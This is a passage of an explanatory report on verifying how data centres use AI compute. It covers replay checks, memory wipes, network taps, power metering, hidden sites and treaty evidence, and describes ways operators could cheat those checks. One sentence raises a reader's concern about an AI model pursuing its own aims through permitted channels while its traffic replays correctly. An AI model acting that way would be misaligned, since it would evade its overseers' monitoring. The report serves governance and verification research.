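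Clymer would measure the explained share by rerunning the declared requests and recording how much GPU time or memory they need. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could inflate this figure by overstating how many times a job ran, or by declaring a model whose answers can be predicted with less computation. They think the hardest trick to prevent is submitting code with unnecessary calculations that the operator skipped in the original run. The replay would match, and the verifier would count the GPU time for those calculations as explained, even though the operator had used it for something else. A zero-knowledge proof may not help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites work showing that a "hollow" model can pass one with little computation.

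How often a rack must be wiped depends on how fast new weights can reach it. Clymer assumes a limit of 100 KB per second for each rack of about 100 GPUs, and a model split into independent parts of 3 GB. Uploading one part would take about eight hours. Wiping the rack every few minutes would erase the part long before the upload finished, unless the developer could split a 100 GB model into 20,000 parts of 5 MB each. Clymer knows of no one who has done that and kept the model's performance.

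By the same arithmetic, a wipe every four hours would also stop a 3 GB upload, since the shorter interval protects against smaller parts. If each wipe takes 43 minutes, wiping this often would take up 18% of the GPU time, which is a lot but at least possible. Clymer also wants more than 99.99% of the memory wiped, since a 1 GB model takes up only 0.005% of a large rack's memory. The 1 GiB that Amodo hopes to leave unwiped is 0.17% of the GPU memory in one of the example site's servers.

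For recomputation, a covert capacity of 0.01% would force the developer to discard 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. In the published results that Clymer cites, performance starts to decline when training uses one in 16 attempts. At the example site, 0.01% of the full 17 bits per token is 340,000 bits per second, and sending out the 70-billion-parameter model at that rate would take 38 days. Approximate replay leaves a covert capacity about 50 times higher than 0.01%. Exact replay could meet the 0.01% threshold for honest records, if the verifier opens enough records to rule out many false ones.

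Clymer originally said none of these measures was obviously feasible at short notice. After further discussion, he added that they probably are, and that he expected prototypes of some within a few months. One reader objected that recomputation means showing the model's weights to an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside and pointed to research on splitting a model so that the verifier sees only part of it. Another reader suggested reading companies' internal documents and banning new releases. Clymer accepted both as valid, but said he wanted measures that hardware could enforce without anyone having to trust the existing chips.

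He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work within these limits, if they can do it at all, assuming AI isn't rapidly speeding up the research. If it were, he sees no fundamental reason the limits would hold, because training might turn out to need far less communication than it does now. Developers could also improve their methods by training thousands of small models, each on a single rack, and sending out only the results.

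### Sites that nobody declared

No record from a monitored site can reveal a second site that never exchanges data with it. Clymer writes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of about 15%. He expects computing power to be easier to count than missiles, but doubts that outsiders could tell whether China had moved 5% of its total to secret data centres. Five percent of the 100 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by 2027 would fill 50 sites as large as the example.

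The taps may help reveal a hidden site that works with a monitored one. A reader of Cankaya's draft suggested that monitored data centres could still train a model together if every hash leaving one matched a hash entering another. Traffic without a match might be going to an undeclared site.

A hidden site that works alone has to be found in other ways, most directly by comparing the number of chips factories have made with the number inspectors can find. The tracking proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would do this for new chips, but not for those sold before it began. Its registry would also have to be very accurate. If it lost track of 1% of 10 million chips, the 100,000 missing ones could fill the example site. Operators would have to hand in broken chips, because otherwise they could report working ones as scrapped.

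Energy data work best for large sites. If each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 GPUs need 140 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. A site with its own power station could stay out of the grid's records, but it would still need fuel and would have to get rid of the heat.

Intelligence agencies can combine such clues with satellite images, purchase records and reports from employees. They may also have a reason to search a particular place if the registry shows that chips went missing there. But a small site could go unnoticed in both power records and satellite images. A site with 2,000 of the example's GPUs would draw about 2.8 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,000 American homes. At 40% utilisation, it could do 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, four times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model needs. Its GPUs would make up 0.02% of a registry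 of 10 million chips.

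## Which rules need which evidence, and how much of it is ready?

A verifier needs more evidence when the parties distrust each other more and when the consequences of being fooled are worse. A hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP is a minor matter to a regulator waiting for a safety report, but much more serious to a government that stopped its own training in return for a promise.

The table applies this to three possible rules. The last column is a judgement based on the strengths and gaps of each kind of evidence.

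| Rule | Who distrusts whom | Cost of missing a violation | Least evidence that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting threshold | The regulator doubts the company's figures, and the company worries about leaks | A developer skips its reports until somebody finds out, and then pays a fine | A declaration that outside records could contradict |
| Export licence with conditions on use | The exporting state doubts a foreign operator and his customers, who fear surveillance or a remote off switch | A rival's developers get computing power they could not buy, and keep the model they trained | Attestation and inspections for location, and sampled workload and customer records for use |
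| Agreement between rival states to limit training | Each state doubts the other, its companies and its chips | Possibly a lasting military or economic lead | Hashed traffic records, replay, compute accounting and a search for undeclared sites |

### A domestic reporting threshold

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that compute thresholds rely on self-reporting because no technical method for verifying training exists. This matters less while the duties are light. A company that crosses a European or Californian threshold mostly has to document and report things, so understating its compute would risk a fine and exposure by a whistleblower in order to avoid paperwork. If crossing the threshold meant that it had to stop training, it would have a much stronger reason to understate its compute, and a declaration would no longer be enough.

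Better evidence would also help when a training run is close to a compute threshold. A log of GPU-hours is consistent with a wide range of FLOP totals, but replaying one segment of the run would show how many FLOP the chips perform per hour. The developer could do this on its own machines while the regulator watches, but only if it had kept the checkpoints. A law could require developers to keep checkpoints and file their hashes well before anyone has a reason to check the run.

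Congress has been considering requiring more declarations. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials would have even less evidence for checking a risk summary than for checking a FLOP figure.

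### An export licence with conditions

An exporting state can offer chips in return for access. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as military ones. If the US could verify how exported chips are used, its companies might sell more of them without giving up the controls' security aims. A foreign operator may accept monitoring that it would refuse from a regulator at home, because otherwise it gets no chips.

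Attestation is reasonable evidence here because the exporting state and NVIDIA are on the same side. Together with a chip registry and occasional inspections, it could confirm that the chips are still where they should be. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state, expects more from G42's planned framework. Combs quotes him saying the framework could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody gains improper access to the company's clusters.

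Improper access could involve relatively few GPUs. At 40% utilisation, the 750 GPUs that reach the threshold in the American export rule could train the 70-billion-parameter model in about eight months. A power meter for the whole building would not reveal this, and the GPUs would attest correctly throughout. The exporting state would need to know who the customers were and what a sample of their workloads did. It could check the sample in a clean room, provided it also inspected the machine there.

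The buyer also has reasons for distrust. An analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai describes Washington's "selective, conditional approval" of chip sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of computing power. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology partly to a 2025 dispute that arose after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Buyers will be much less willing to accept a monitoring device that can also switch off a chip than one that can only report on it.

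### An agreement between rival states

In a treaty, each state may be both prover and verifier, and neither can fine the other. Each also has to assume that companies, chip makers and data-centre staff on the other side will help their government cheat. This rules out attestation as the main evidence, although it might still add a little to the other evidence.

Some treaties would need less than the last row of the table lists. If two states only agreed not to train models ten times larger than those they already serve, guarded limits on the traffic between groups of GPUs might be enough at declared sites. Checking a promise that a site runs only inference requires traffic records, replay and an explanation for the spare capacity.

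Either treaty would also need a search for undeclared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an April version of the paper on the Secure Gateway Device, leaves that problem outside its scope. When a reader raised the same gap in Cankaya's working paper, Cankaya agreed it was very important and said the solutions looked more political than technical to him.

### How much detail should the verifier collect?

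Cankaya wants evidence of every forward pass because totals are of little use for checking compliance with most of the rules that rival states might want. For example, a treaty might forbid certain uses of a model, or require that its written reasoning stay readable to humans. The share of inference at a site would be the same whether or not the operator complied with either rule. Detailed records also let the parties agree on new rules later without installing new hardware.

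Readers challenged him in the comments on the online version of the paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*. One of them called his standard too much for now and argued for defences that are cheap, broad and coarse. Cloud providers already collect telemetry to run their machines, so a classifier could sort workloads into training, inference and "potentially training". The last verdict wouldn't have to prove anything, because it would only trigger an inspection. Baker and colleagues treat this kind of classification as a supplement, while the commenter would make it the backbone of the system. (The commenter disclosed a small stake, having applied to work on a project about detecting training from network traffic.)

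Coarse classification reveals little private information, because the telemetry doesn't contain weights or conversations. But it isn't very robust, since a cheat who knew the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built could often evade it. An inspector who responds to an alarm also needs a record of what the GPUs were doing. Without one, the operator can stop the job, delete the model and say that the alarm was a mistake.

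Detailed records are riskier to keep. The operator's archive of customers' conversations would be a target for thieves, and courts might demand access to it. Cankaya requires that the monitoring add no significant risk of exposing the operator's data, but the archive itself creates a risk even if the verifier never sees it.

Another commenter thought that exact replay would be unworkable because every program and library would have to behave identically each time. They argued that this burden would push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya answered that inference software is usually repeatable already, and the commenter conceded the point. For training, Cankaya suggested relying on audits of finished models until better methods are ready. The commenter replied that suspicious results are hardest to interpret in such audits.

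The two also disagreed about false alarms. The commenter objected that random sampling deters a cheat only if an alarm means cheating. If AI inspectors often flag innocent conversations, a cheat can make his violations look about as suspicious as those conversations and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing alarms. An agreed procedure for investigating alarms would not solve this, because the inspectors' error rate limits what any investigation can establish. This is a serious objection to rules about the purpose of a conversation, but a much weaker one to a rule that allows only listed models, because the verifier can check that rule exactly.

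A third reader asked about an AI model that pursues its own aims through permitted channels, a threat the paper leaves out. Such a model's traffic would replay correctly because the model produced it, and it might not be deterred by the risk of being caught.

For the inference-only claim, the coarse and detailed approaches complement each other fairly well. Recording everything as hashes takes the verifier little work, but opening the records takes a lot and is intrusive. Coarse alarms could help the verifier choose which records to open in addition to the random sample.

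### Six layers

Baker and colleagues would avoid relying on any one kind of evidence. They describe six layers:

1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Network taps on the links between chips
3. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with partial replay
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. Interviews with staff
6. Work by national intelligence agencies

A full version of any layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, and the others are there in case it fails. The benefit of adding layers depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each of the six layers had only a 30% chance of catching a certain violation. If they failed independently, the violation would escape all six about 12% of the time. If the first three shared a weakness, such as a guard who takes bribes, and therefore failed together, it would escape about 24% of the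 time.

The layers that rely on people are the most readily available. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If each accomplice had a 2% chance of reporting the violation in a given year, a violation involving 100 people would have an 87% chance of being reported that year, compared with 22% for one involving 12. As AI agents take over more of the engineering, cheating will probably require fewer accomplices.

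Each of the six layers also gives the verifier a way to intrude. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action that the equipment makes possible. The limit on project size may not last if developers learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume they will in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The verifier would then have to monitor small sites as well.

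### "Verifiable" today and in five years

Harack and colleagues make three other pessimistic assumptions: that better algorithms will quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. They still conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and their ratings show which ones.

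| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge about AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

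The example operator's claim belongs in the fourth row, so the optimistic headline does not yet apply to it. The "yes" in the last column depends on two things that nobody has built at scale: verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can analyse secret records without revealing them. If rival states can't agree on processors that both trust, they would need a substitute for the shared data centre, such as Cankaya's sealed room.

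### Readiness by component

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The 10% target looks realistic. His highest estimates for taps at all three places in the network, plus the parts for blocking other leaks, total about 3%, though this excludes guards, evaluation rooms and the GPU time used by memory wipes. The schedule is more doubtful, given the state of the components.

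| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Commercial attestation of devices and software | Open, well-tested designs in leading chips, and a way to identify workloads despite disguises |
| Power meters and other sensors | Tests on single GPUs and servers | A reliable estimate of the best achievable utilisation, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Network taps | Designs, simulations and a pilot in progress | A hardware warden, and assurance that every tap is correctly installed |
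| Replay | Exact results for some inference | Secure replay servers, attacks by independent testers, and a practical method for large training runs |
| Evaluation environments | Prototypes that rely on one chip maker | A small cluster that both sides can secure, and a safe way to report results |
| Memory wipes | An estimated 43 minutes per GB200 tray without disks, about 24 hours with them | A faster method for disks, and less unwiped memory |
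| Whistleblowing and interviews | Established practice in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |

Some of these gaps come from Baker and colleagues' list of open problems, and others from Amodo Design's status report, whose grades Lucid Computing summarises. Amodo rates physical security, the installation of taps, the security of replay servers and the reporting of results as "not on track". Independent testers have not started attacking replay.

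Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on these problems. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of those solutions are still only proposals.

### Lucid's testbed

Lucid is trying to fill the testing gap with a project in Europe. It is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on its clusters. Its examples of claims to test include that a cluster ran only inference during the reporting period, which is almost exactly the example operator's claim.

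The first version of the testbed covers three kinds of claim:

- Where the computing takes place, based on the server's hardware identity and an audit of its location
- How the operator uses it, based on a comparison of his signed manifest with telemetry
- Which model is loaded, based on attestation from a trusted execution environment

A small control module in each server starts before the main computer, checks its firmware and signs the power readings. A programmable network card and a traffic limiter control what enters and leaves. Another machine in the cluster compares all these signals with the manifest and issues a signed receipt. The system never stores the full traffic, which protects customers better than Cankaya's archive would but means that nobody can examine past traffic later. Lucid also plans to develop prototypes for replay.

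The institute's own security testers will attack the system, including with forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. They write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and a protocol agreed beforehand requires the results to be published even if the system fails. This independence may be more valuable than any single device, because most methods in this field have been tested by their own designers.

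To pass, the system must estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10%, measured against benchmarks on H100s. It must also detect traffic above the approved limit and GPUs moved without permission. Lucid must fix every serious vulnerability the testers find.

Whether a 10% error is small enough depends on the site. If the example operator's GPUs did 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of inference in a month, a 10% error would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would stand out. If the GPUs also read three prompt tokens for every token they generated, the total would be four times as high, and the error would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, larger than the hidden run. The 10% figure also comes from a benchmark, and a cheating operator could choose numbers that take less energy to process.

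Lucid gives the project 18 months and does not seem to have published any test results yet. It says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. The example site would need 12,500 such servers. Lucid thinks the hardest parts of scaling up are the number of devices and the need to assure their installation.

### Government support in 2026

Amodo recounts that in a letter on 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nine days later the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), which turns the request into a list of policies.

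The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, at least $84 million a year for all its work. CAISI would lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware testbeds, run prize competitions with philanthropic money and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing in foreign countries without those countries' cooperation. These recommendations do not commit the government to act.

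In June, the government thought verification tools were not mature enough to support an international treaty, according to Free Times. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to hold talks about AI safety, and the Institute for Progress suggests using the talks to prepare verification measures jointly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that disputes over access and verification will make the talks fragile. Amodo also needs governments and companies to decide which claims they most want to check, because some of the tools work for only one kind of claim.
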